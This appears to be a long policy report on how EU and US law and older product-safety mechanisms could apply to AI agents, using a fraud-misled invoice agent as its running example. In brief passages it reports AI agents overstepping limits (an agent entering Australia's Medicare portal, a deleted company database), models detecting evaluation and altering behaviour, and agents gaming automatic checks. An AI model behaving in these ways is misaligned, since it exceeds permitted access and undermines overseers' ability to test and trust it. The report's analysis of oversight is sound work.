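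Like the FDA's database of device reports, the collection lacks exposure data, so nobody can turn its counts into rates. Pan and colleagues propose public registers that record how many agents are in use, and either how many hours they run or how often they call a tool. Providers that run agents on their own servers already hold much of this information, because they charge customers by use.

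## What the law now requires of AI agents in Europe and the United States

Suppose a software company sells an agent to a small furniture wholesaler. The agent reads the wholesaler's email, extracts the amounts from suppliers' invoices, checks them against orders and tells the bank to pay. The agent runs on a language model from a third company. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails new bank details, and the agent sends €40,000 to the wrong account. Very little of the new AI law in Europe or the United States covers a loss like this.

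### When the AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, and the agent as a whole counts as an AI system. The Act regulates models and systems separately, so the model's maker and the software company that builds the agent have different duties.

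The software company's duties depend mostly on whether its agent is high-risk. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift, or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes employment decisions and credit scoring. A listed system can still avoid that status if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision.

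Neither route applies to the wholesaler's agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common kinds of agent to the rules they trigger, and places agents that only process invoices or manage email outside the high-risk category. But agents with the same design can face very different rules. If the wholesaler's agent also ranked job applications that arrive by email, or judged which private customers could buy on credit, it would probably be high-risk.

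A provider can't keep its agent out of the EU's high-risk category just by calling it general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the instructions or contracts contradict it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* adds that advertising is also taken into account, and that human oversight alone does not exempt a system.

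If the wholesaler decides on its own to use the agent to rank applicants, it becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties. The software company must then supply documentation and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk uses. Few small firms could carry out a provider's duties, and many may not realise they have them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

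### What high-risk status would require

If the software company did sell a version that ranks job applicants, it would have to manage risks for as long as the product is in use, make the agent appropriately accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The company would normally certify for itself that it meets these requirements, as an American carmaker does, without a regulator's approval.

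The wholesaler, as the deployer, would have lighter duties. It would have to follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the agent's logs, and suspend use if a serious risk appeared.

Article 72 of the Act requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, not just wait for complaints. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. But the provider doesn't have to publish how much its customers use the agent, so outsiders still couldn't calculate a failure rate.

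Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* gives the general deadline as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* gives shorter deadlines of ten days for a death and two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority that receives a report has seven days to take appropriate measures.

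The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system. The reports go to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that if the exact place is unknown, the deployer's business address is used instead. That would avoid one gap in the American reports on AI medical devices, none of which gave a location.

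The American system still has a weakness. The duty to report depends on a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm, and the provider is the first to judge this. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent's failure may come from the model, a tool or the deployer's settings, and different companies hold the evidence about each.

The provider also needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) stresses that a provider may have to wait for a new certificate. The wait should be short for most listed purposes, including employment, because the provider does the assessment itself.

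Changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start don't count, so this rule works rather like the FDA's change control plans. Neither addresses unannounced changes by the model's maker.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties binds the software company yet. They should have started on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* records its publication on 24 July, nine days before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

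- 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

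The postponement covers only the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set the main duties for them, so it does not formally delay Articles 72 and 73. But until that definition takes effect, there are presumably no high-risk systems to report on. Systems already on sale when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Congress made a similar exception for existing medical devices in 1976, but the Act's exemption should matter less because agents change so often.

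Some rules do apply to the wholesaler's agent today. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of the Act and new transparency rules began on 2 August. Suppliers who exchange emails with the agent must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also covers the agent because email contains personal data. If the agent sent the payroll to the wrong address, the wholesaler would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. Few other duties can be triggered by an agent's ordinary mistakes, and this one doesn't apply when a mistake loses only money.

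### Duties on the maker of the model

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Every maker must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. Gardhouse and colleagues find this duty vague. A maker might report good results on many tasks and add only general warnings, so a software company building on the model would not learn how often it accepts a fake invoice as real.

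Makers of the most capable models have to do more. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The maker must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and 24 companies have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta.

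Under the code, every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Tests for these may also improve an agent's everyday behaviour, since a model that resists manipulation is harder to defraud. But a signatory doesn't have to measure how reliably its model pays invoices.

Under European Commission guidelines that Nannini and colleagues describe, a software company that adapts another company's model takes on the model maker's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Few companies that build agents on somebody else's model would come close to that threshold.

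### Does the Act fit products that keep changing?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act treats AI as a stable product, with clear roles in its supply chain and with boundaries and risks that a company can determine before sale. But an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it gets later. *Mind The Gap* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that the separation between provider and deployer breaks down when an agent combines parts from several companies.

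Some parts of their argument apply less well to the wholesaler's agent than others. For example, accuracy makes little sense as a standard when a task has no single right answer, such as allocating scarce housing assistance. But an invoice has a correct amount and a correct account, so anyone can check whether the agent got them right.

The criticism of human oversight is stronger. A provider of a high-risk system must enable people to understand and stop it. Gardhouse and colleagues find that deployers have no clear duty to implement all the recommended oversight measures, even though they control the agent's permissions. Stopping an agent also does little good once it has sent the money. The companies that make an agent's tools mostly fall outside the Act's categories, so the Act may not regulate the maker of a faulty payment connector.

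Few officials are available to fill these gaps. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, and their work covered much more than safety. Its senior technical posts paid $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 at the nonprofit METR.

Nannini and colleagues had already answered earlier versions of this criticism, objecting that the critics overlook the practical layer of the law, including technical standards still in preparation. They think a provider should start by listing everything its agent does, which data and systems it touches, and whom it affects. They report that the draft cybersecurity standard gives the example of an email agent that would be allowed to read messages but not to send or delete them. A similar limit on payments to new accounts would have stopped the fraud, regardless of how the model assessed the payment.

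This answer is convincing for risks that a provider can control through permissions, but less so for changes in behaviour. Nannini and colleagues themselves conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. They take this as a reason to keep such agents off the market, while Gardhouse and colleagues take it as a reason to change how regulators work.

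In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg propose moving oversight to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools. That would suit the wholesaler's case, because this software controls the payment.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a software manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect even if it took reasonable care. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, and that a contract can't take away the victim's rights. The maker of a defective model inside the agent can also be liable.

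Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect didn't exist when the product went on sale. The directive also makes it liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply necessary security updates, as long as it controls the software. This suits agents much better, because an update may introduce a fault after the product is sold.

Victims also get help with evidence. Suppose an agent tidying a freelance designer's computer deletes the family photographs. If the designer presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

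But the directive doesn't help the wholesaler. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. It wouldn't cover a purely financial loss, or the loss of a company's live database, as in the Replit case. The wholesaler will also have trouble recovering the money from the bank. ActuIA reports that on 13 October JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details.

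National governments have to write the directive into their own law, and not all will do so in time. Austria's draft was open for comment until 12 November. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Courts in a country that is late must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't apply the directive itself against a private company. For a while, Austrian victims may therefore have to rely on the old law, which deducts €500 from claims for property damage.

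### Federal measures in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI agents. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. It concerns only the makers of those models, not companies that use them to build products such as invoice agents.

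The US government has been less restrained in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies send abroad or share with foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these interventions amount to licensing.

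These events show that the government can remove a model from the market within days. But an agent that relied on one of the withdrawn models would have had to stop work for 19 days or switch to another model, which might handle invoices differently. Companies also can't prepare well for a test whose terms they don't know, and in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

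### State laws on catastrophic incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar thresholds but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Gardhouse and colleagues note that rules aimed at large developers avoid the problem of classifying each product, but may miss capable agents from smaller firms. A threshold based on training operations can also miss capable models that were trained efficiently.

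California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An agent would have to misdirect 25,000 payments of $40,000 at once to reach that sum. Reportable incidents include harm from such a risk, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, so California's rules probably would not have required a report even if the break-in had happened there.

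| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Would the mistaken payment count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | No |
| EU code for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days | No |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data that puts people at risk | 72 hours | Only if personal data leaked too |
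| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | No |

### Contracts and negligence

If the wholesaler were American, its best chance of recovering the money would be a claim under its contract with the software company. Software contracts often limit compensation to the fees the customer paid in the past year. At $50 a month, that is $600, or 1.5% of a $40,000 loss. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms.

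A business can seldom avoid the contract's terms by suing for negligence. In most states, it can't use a negligence claim to recover a purely financial loss from a product it bought. Even where it can, the software company will argue that the wholesaler was careless to let an agent pay new accounts without approval. People outside the contract have a better claim if the agent's mistake injures them or damages their property.

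Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every U.S. state has adopted, the wholesaler can also be bound by a contract its agent forms, even if no person reviewed the agent's actions. If the agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50, the wholesaler may have to pay for all 500.

A low limit on compensation gives the provider less reason to fix faults. Suppose a warning about changed bank details would cost the software company $100,000 a year to run and would prevent ten losses of $40,000 among its customers. The warning would save customers $400,000 but save the company only $6,000 in compensation. The company may still add the warning to keep its customers, provided customers know how often such losses happen.

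The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that exaggerates its product's reliability. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general content. Such enforcement is a useful check on false advertising, but a provider can avoid it by making no specific claims.

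### The proposals of late 2026

The main American proposals concern the most powerful models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and laboratories would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

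Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. The charge is less convincing because Anthropic would bear the costs along with its closest rivals. But established laboratories can afford such fixed costs more easily than newcomers can.

An earlier Anthropic draft was weaker in at least one respect. In October, Politico published the confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before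 Congress.

The leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The wording matters to ordinary buyers as well as AI laboratories, because state law governs most contract and negligence claims. A broad override could remove remedies for everyday failures in return for federal rules that address only catastrophes.

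In Europe, the debate is about compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links renewed calls for such a law to recent incidents with agents, including some during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is split over liability rules. One Green member argued that a phone charger that explodes is not considered innovative.

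The withdrawn directive would have made it easier for both companies and individuals to prove that somebody's carelessness with AI had caused harm. It would have done little for the wholesaler, though, because it provided a right to obtain evidence only for high-risk systems and did not apply to claims under a contract.

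## Which mechanisms could transfer to AI agents

Hardly any of the new AI law applies when a wholesaler's AI agent pays a fraudster. Some of the other tools that regulators have used for older products would suit agents well, but others worked only because boilers, drugs or cars had some feature that agents lack.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What the regulator could see | Time it took | Who bore the harm | Was withdrawal feasible? |
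|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal-on-metal hips | Injury reports, but no rates | About two years from clearance to the maker's recall | Patients | From sale, yes; from patients, only by another operation |
| Makena | A completed trial that found no benefit | Four years from the result to the end of approval | Pregnant women and whoever paid for the drug | Yes, after a hearing |
| German health apps | A study that the maker must supply | 12 to 24 months, by deadline | Mainly insurers | Yes, the listing ends |
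| Tesla's Autopilot | Crashes, but not miles | 28 months to a recall | Drivers and others on the road | NHTSA accepted an update instead |
| Cruise's robotaxis | Mileage, crash reports and what the company chose to show | 22 days | A pedestrian | Yes, the company owned a few hundred cars |
| Steamboats after 1852 | The boiler itself, every year and on surprise visits | Immediate, if the boiler failed the test | Passengers and crew | Yes, one boat at a time |
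| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | Nothing until OpenAI's email | 84 days to learn of it | An agency that had never used the agent | Probably, since OpenAI controlled the agent |

Regulators acted fastest when the product needed their continuing permission and few people depended on it, and slowest when they had to build a case against a company that was still earning money from the product. Good evidence alone didn't make them act quickly, as the Makena case shows.

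An agent that runs on its provider's servers is in principle easier to watch and withdraw than anything else in the table. The provider can record every action and switch off a version within minutes. But regulators see almost none of those records, and the people an agent harms may have no dealings with the provider.

### Ten mechanisms

In the table, a hosted agent is one whose model runs on a company's servers. An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run.

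| Mechanism | What made it work or fail | Do agents meet the condition? | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence to an earlier version | A sound starting point and small differences | Seldom, since a new model can change everything | Test every version against a fixed standard too |
| Premarket trials | A stated use and a measurable result | Only for named tasks | Approve uses instead of whole agents |
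| Change control plans | The maker could foresee and test its changes | Yes for its own changes, no for its model supplier's | Make suppliers announce changes and keep old models running |
| Version identifiers | Somebody recorded them at each use | Yes, software can do it | Cover tools and permissions as well as the model |
| Incident reports with exposure data | People noticed failures, and somebody counted use | Providers count use, but many failures go unnoticed | Report task totals and search logs for failures |
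| Forced rollback | One party could reach every copy | Hosted agents yes, open-weight models no | Keep a tested earlier version ready |
| Time-limited authorisation | Expiry was automatic and buyers could cope | Evidence comes fast, but buyers grow dependent | Let permissions lapse instead of the product |
| Staged permissions | Early stages exposed the faults that mattered later | Partly, because rare faults slip through | Tie each permission to a number of checked tasks |
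| Liability | Victims could trace the harm and collect | Often not | Preserve logs and restrict caps on compensation |
| Insurance with inspection | The insurer paid for its mistakes and could refuse cover | Not yet, because one fault can hit every customer | Stagger updates and let insurers inspect permissions |

### What a failure-free record proves

Most of these mechanisms need a rule for deciding when an agent has done well enough. For example, a run of about 30,000 tasks without a serious failure supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that such failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 tasks. In general, the number of tasks required is about three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out.

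A service that runs a million tasks a day completes 30,000 in about 43 minutes, but a firm that gives its agent 200 tasks a day would need 150 days. By then the provider may well have changed the model, and the count would have to start again. The evidence therefore has to combine data from many customers.

Those 43 minutes are useful only if somebody detects the failures. If reviewers notice one serious failure in ten, a clean record of 30,000 tasks shows only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A provider can estimate how much its reviewers miss by planting failures. If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted failures, the service needs about 50,000 clean tasks instead of 30,000. Checking tasks also takes far longer than running them. At ten minutes a task, 30,000 tasks would keep one person busy for nearly three years. Automatic checks are faster, but agents that cheat often do so by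 passing such checks without doing the task properly.

The tasks also have to be similar. If 1% of them involve paying a new account, 30,000 tasks include only 300 such payments, enough to rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 100. Showing that the failure rate for payments to new accounts is below 1 in 10,000 takes three million tasks, or three days. Even that result may not predict future failures, because a fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it again.

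A limit of one serious failure per 10,000 tasks may also be too lax. A service running a million tasks a day at that rate would have 100 serious failures every day. It would have to run for a month without a serious failure to rule out a rate above 1 in 10 million.

However, a rule that allows no failures rejects many good agents. An agent that fails in 1 in 20,000 tasks, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. Allowing up to two failures in about 63,000 tasks gives the same confidence and raises this agent's chance of passing to 39%.

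### Testing before release

Equivalence weakened device review because nobody had to compare the newest device with the first. With agents that comparison is easy, as long as the old version still runs. In the earlier example, telling a failure rate of 4% from one of 4.2% took about 154,000 patients in each group. If two versions of an agent split a million tasks a day evenly, each would complete 154,000 in under eight hours. Equivalence could therefore work for small updates, if every version also had to meet a fixed standard for each type of task, because an average over all tasks could hide a new weakness in one type.

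A premarket trial is feasible for an agent that pays invoices, because anyone can check the result, but no trial can cover everything that a general-purpose agent might do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) also points out a problem that drug trials don't have: recent models detect when somebody is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this. Shadow deployment makes the test harder for the model to tell from ordinary use, because the tasks are real.

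Staged permissions fit agents best, because software can enforce them whatever the model does. Suppose the wholesaler accepts an expected loss from serious failures of €0.50 per payment.

1. At first the agent only proposes payments, and an employee approves each one.
2. After 3,000 correct proposals in a row, which rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000, it may pay known suppliers up to €500 by itself. The expected loss is then at most €500 ÷ 1,000 = €0.50.
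3. After 30,000 correct payments, the limit rises to €5,000. The expected loss is still at most €0.50.
4. Payments to new accounts always need a person's approval.

At 100 payments a day, the wholesaler would take 300 working days to reach the third step using only its own results, so it would want to count results from other customers with the same version and similar settings. The process also depends on an employee who still reads the proposals after approving a few thousand good ones, which is doubtful unless errors are planted in some of them.

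Releasing a product in stages does more to limit the harm from a rare fault than to find the fault, as Cruise's permits showed. If a provider first sends a new version 1% of a million daily tasks, a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 tasks causes about ten failures on the first day, instead of the 1,000 it would cause in a full release. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) similarly proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access to powerful models before the public.

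### Updates and version numbers

A provider with a change control plan could release weekly updates, which regulators wouldn't have time to review individually. The plan would cover changes the provider makes itself, such as adding a tool. When the underlying model changes, the provider needs notice from the model's supplier and access to the old model for long enough to test the new one. Large providers may get both by contract, but small ones probably can't, so it would be better to require every model supplier to offer them.

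An agent's software can add a version code to every entry in its log, so nobody has to remember to record it. The code has to identify the whole configuration, because a failure may come from the model, the instructions, a tool or a permission.

This detail makes evidence slower to collect. Three models, four sets of tools and five levels of permission make 60 configurations, so a million tasks a day gives each configuration fewer than 17,000 on average. Reaching 30,000 tasks then takes nearly two days, instead of 43 minutes for all configurations combined, and rare configurations may never get there. Somebody will have to decide which differences are too small to matter, and that decision can go wrong in the same way that equivalence did.

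### Incident reports and private logs

Carmakers don't have to report exposure data, but agent providers could supply it because they already count use for billing. A regulator could use monthly usage totals for each version and type of task to calculate failure rates without reading anybody's messages.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI because even perfectly designed policies can't prevent every serious harm. It says existing regulators may be able to address some of the reported problems without new powers. *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, would include near misses. If a safeguard blocks 99 out of 100 wrong payments by an agent, a fault will produce about 100 reportable events for every actual loss, so it will show up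 much sooner.

Reports still miss problems that nobody notices, as in the Medicare case. Somebody has to search the logs to find them. Because the logs may contain customers' emails, bank details and medical records, a government copy of them would itself be dangerous.

A system like Sentinel, which the FDA uses to monitor drug safety, would avoid this problem because companies would search their own logs and return only the totals. The regulator would need to audit a sample, since each company would be searching for its own mistakes. Very small totals might still identify a customer. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* makes repeated local monitoring central to health AI, and the totals for agents should also show differences between deployers.

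Gardhouse and colleagues point out that when several agents interact, no single company has all the information needed to understand a failure. They suggest that one central body, such as the EU's AI Office, pool the information regulators already collect.

### Rollback and the businesses that depend on an agent

Authorities can already cut off hosted AI quickly. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, European authorities can in some circumstances ask other companies to block the interface through which software reaches an AI system. The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models took effect immediately. Sexton reports that the order came after another company found a way around one model's guardrails, and that the government later lifted it but never explained what had changed. Sexton wants such decisions to have a time limit and be as reversible as possible.

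Returning to an earlier version is often better than switching an agent off. Suppose a new version earns a business €1 a task, but 1 in 1,000 tasks ends in a serious failure that costs €2,000. Failures then cost an average of €2 a task, twice what the agent earns. The old version is slower and earns €0.90 a task, but it fails in only 1 in 5,000, so its failures cost an average of €0.40 a task. Going back to it would earn the business a net €0.50 a task, while switching the agent off would earn nothing and leave the work undone.

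Going back to an earlier version works only if that version still runs and connects to the customer's other systems. It may also have a security hole that the new one fixed. Providers would have to keep at least one earlier version patched and tested, which costs money, but much less than a sudden stop would cost their customers.

Time-limited authorisation has the same problem, because a regulator will hesitate to let an agent expire if thousands of firms depend on it. The regulator should therefore let only a permission expire, not the whole product. If the maker of the invoice agent doesn't deliver the required evidence in time, the agent goes back to proposing payments for an employee to approve. The deadlines could be short, because makers of agents could deliver this evidence in weeks instead of years.

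For a business with 100 payments a day, at two minutes each, that means a little over three hours of extra work a day. A business with 10,000 would need about 42 more full-time employees, and it will have dismissed the people who used to do this work. Large deployers should have to show beforehand how they would handle it.

### Models that nobody can recall

A regulator can't force everyone back to an earlier version once a model's weights are public. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes requiring sites that host models to remove dangerous ones and to tell regulators about any they can't remove. This would stop new downloads from the main sites, but people could keep using the copies they already have. An open-weight model, like a hip implant, is therefore harder to withdraw than a cloud service. This strengthens the case for requiring stronger evidence before release, as Acemoglu and Lensman's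 model of irreversible adoption implies.

Regulators would still have some control over agents built on open-weight models, because a company that sells such an agent is a provider like any other. It can limit permissions, keep logs and send updates. This control would not extend to people who run the model privately.

Open weights also have two advantages for safety. A supplier cannot change or withdraw a copy of the model that a business runs itself, and outside researchers can test the exact version in use.

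### Liability, and insurers who inspect

An agent's log could make harm easier to trace than harm from a drug or an implant. But the company that the victim wants to sue may hold the log, or several companies may each hold part of it. A duty to keep logs for a fixed period and disclose them to victims would help, as would a rule that a contract can't cap compensation when a safeguard the provider promised was missing.

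The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the law to divide liability proportionately along the supply chain. This is fair, but a small business can't easily sue several companies at once. Letting the business claim its whole loss from the company that sold it the agent would be more practical. The seller could then recover a share from its suppliers.

Insurance like Hartford's boiler coverage is harder to provide for agents, because one fault can hit every customer at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $1 million in a typical year and almost never more than $2 million. If all the firms use the same agent, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update harms them all, the average is still $1 million a year, but a year with such an update costs the insurer $100 million. This may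 be one reason major insurers have tried to exclude AI from corporate policies.

Staggered updates would help here too. If a faulty version reaches ten of the 1,000 firms before somebody stops it, the loss is $1 million. An insurer could make staggering a condition of cover, along with limits on what an agent may pay or delete. The insurer can inspect both, as Hartford's engineers inspected boilers.

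### The case for an FDA for AI

The most ambitious proposals would combine several of these mechanisms in one agency that approves AI before sale. Tutt (2017) made the best-known early case for such an agency in *An FDA for Algorithms*. Tutt's agency would leave most software alone and concentrate on programs whose behaviour is hard to predict or explain. It could approve a program only for certain uses, such as automatic cruise control on highways, and punish anyone who sold or used it for anything else.

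Tutt thinks courts would act too slowly, because an algorithm may make grave errors very rarely or do harm that emerges only over years. Regulators could evaluate these systems even though nobody fully understands how they work. Drug companies often can't predict what a drug will do in the body either, so regulators rely on trials.

One of Tutt's sample standards would require a self-driving car to show, with 95% confidence, that it has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Even without a single fatal crash, this would take about 265 million miles, or two and a half years for Waymo's fleet at two million miles a week. Showing that the car meets Tutt's limit of 80 injuries per 100 million miles would take under four million miles, or about two weeks. Tests before sale can therefore measure fairly common harms, but the rarest harms can't be measured until the product is in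 wide use.

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and concluded that general-purpose models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk devices, and more novel. It recommends one approval for the model and another for each high-risk application. It also admits that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow uses, that the cost could favour large companies, and that a regulator might rely too heavily on the industry's own experts.

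*What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation*, from the AI Now Institute, reports a discussion among experts on the FDA and AI. They thought this kind of review suits applications much better than the models underneath, because nobody can list all the harms a general model might do. They also thought a regulator has the most power just before a product goes on sale, when the company badly wants its permission. Makena's long stay on the market supports this second view.

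*Certified Safe* (2024) takes the opposite view on where to intervene and adapts a procedure from aircraft certification for the most capable models.

1. A developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power asks for permission to train the model. It submits a timetable, estimates of what the model will be able to do, and proof of security.
2. During training, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy, and the developer proposes an experiment for each item.
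3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them.
4. The approval states where the model may be used and which safeguards must continue.

### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts

Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA's power over drugs, and Carson Ezell raised doubts about such schemes in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They see one clear benefit, which *Certified Safe* quotes. Companies test more because a regulator usually demands more of them than they would demand of themselves. But Carpenter and Ezell think AI fits poorly into "the world of large samples and well-defined risks" in which approval works.

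American rules for rocket launches limit expected public casualties to 0.0001 per launch. *Certified Safe* largely concedes that nobody can calculate anything so exact for an advanced model, but says regulators could instead require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or gather data in a protected test environment.

Carpenter and Ezell's objection is much stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary failures. A service that handles a million tasks a day produces larger samples than any drug trial, and a payment to the wrong account is a well-defined event, so regulators could use statistics to decide whether to approve an invoice agent. For a model that might help somebody build a weapon, they would have to rely mainly on argument and expert judgment.

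They also warn that regulators may set standards that assume future harms will be no worse than past ones. This mistake is easy to make with agents, because their tools and permissions keep growing. Approving agents only for stated uses gives some protection, since a new use needs new evidence, but it doesn't protect against unforeseen harms within an approved use.

Another worry is that there may be too many companies to supervise. *Certified Safe* answers that very few can afford to train the most capable models. By the paper's own figures, this answer won't hold for long, because a model at the threshold it discusses cost over $150 million to train in 2024, and one with the same capabilities would cost $1 million by 2028. The answer also doesn't apply to agents, because many firms can build them on another company's model. An approval agency would have to limit itself to a few dangerous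 uses, such as moving large sums of money or controlling equipment, and leave the rest to reporting and liability.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that AI models, unlike pills, often last only 10 to 15 months and have no specific use to test. The timing is a real difficulty, because the FDA's median review of a new drug took 11 months in 2022, down from 32.5 in 1980, and a review that long could outlast the model. Even the 112-day goal for 510(k) clearance would take up a quarter to more than a third of the model's life. Approval of a specific use could last longer if a change control plan let the provider replace the model and repeat the agreed tests. The lack of a specific use is a reason against approving general models, but a much weaker one against approving an agent for paying invoices.

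In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that the administration was considering requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this with drug review. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) accepted that the cybersecurity risks behind this idea were real but called government approval the wrong response. The critics are right about the wording, since no agency can prove a general model safe. Drug approval doesn't prove safety either, since it weighs a drug's risks against its benefits.

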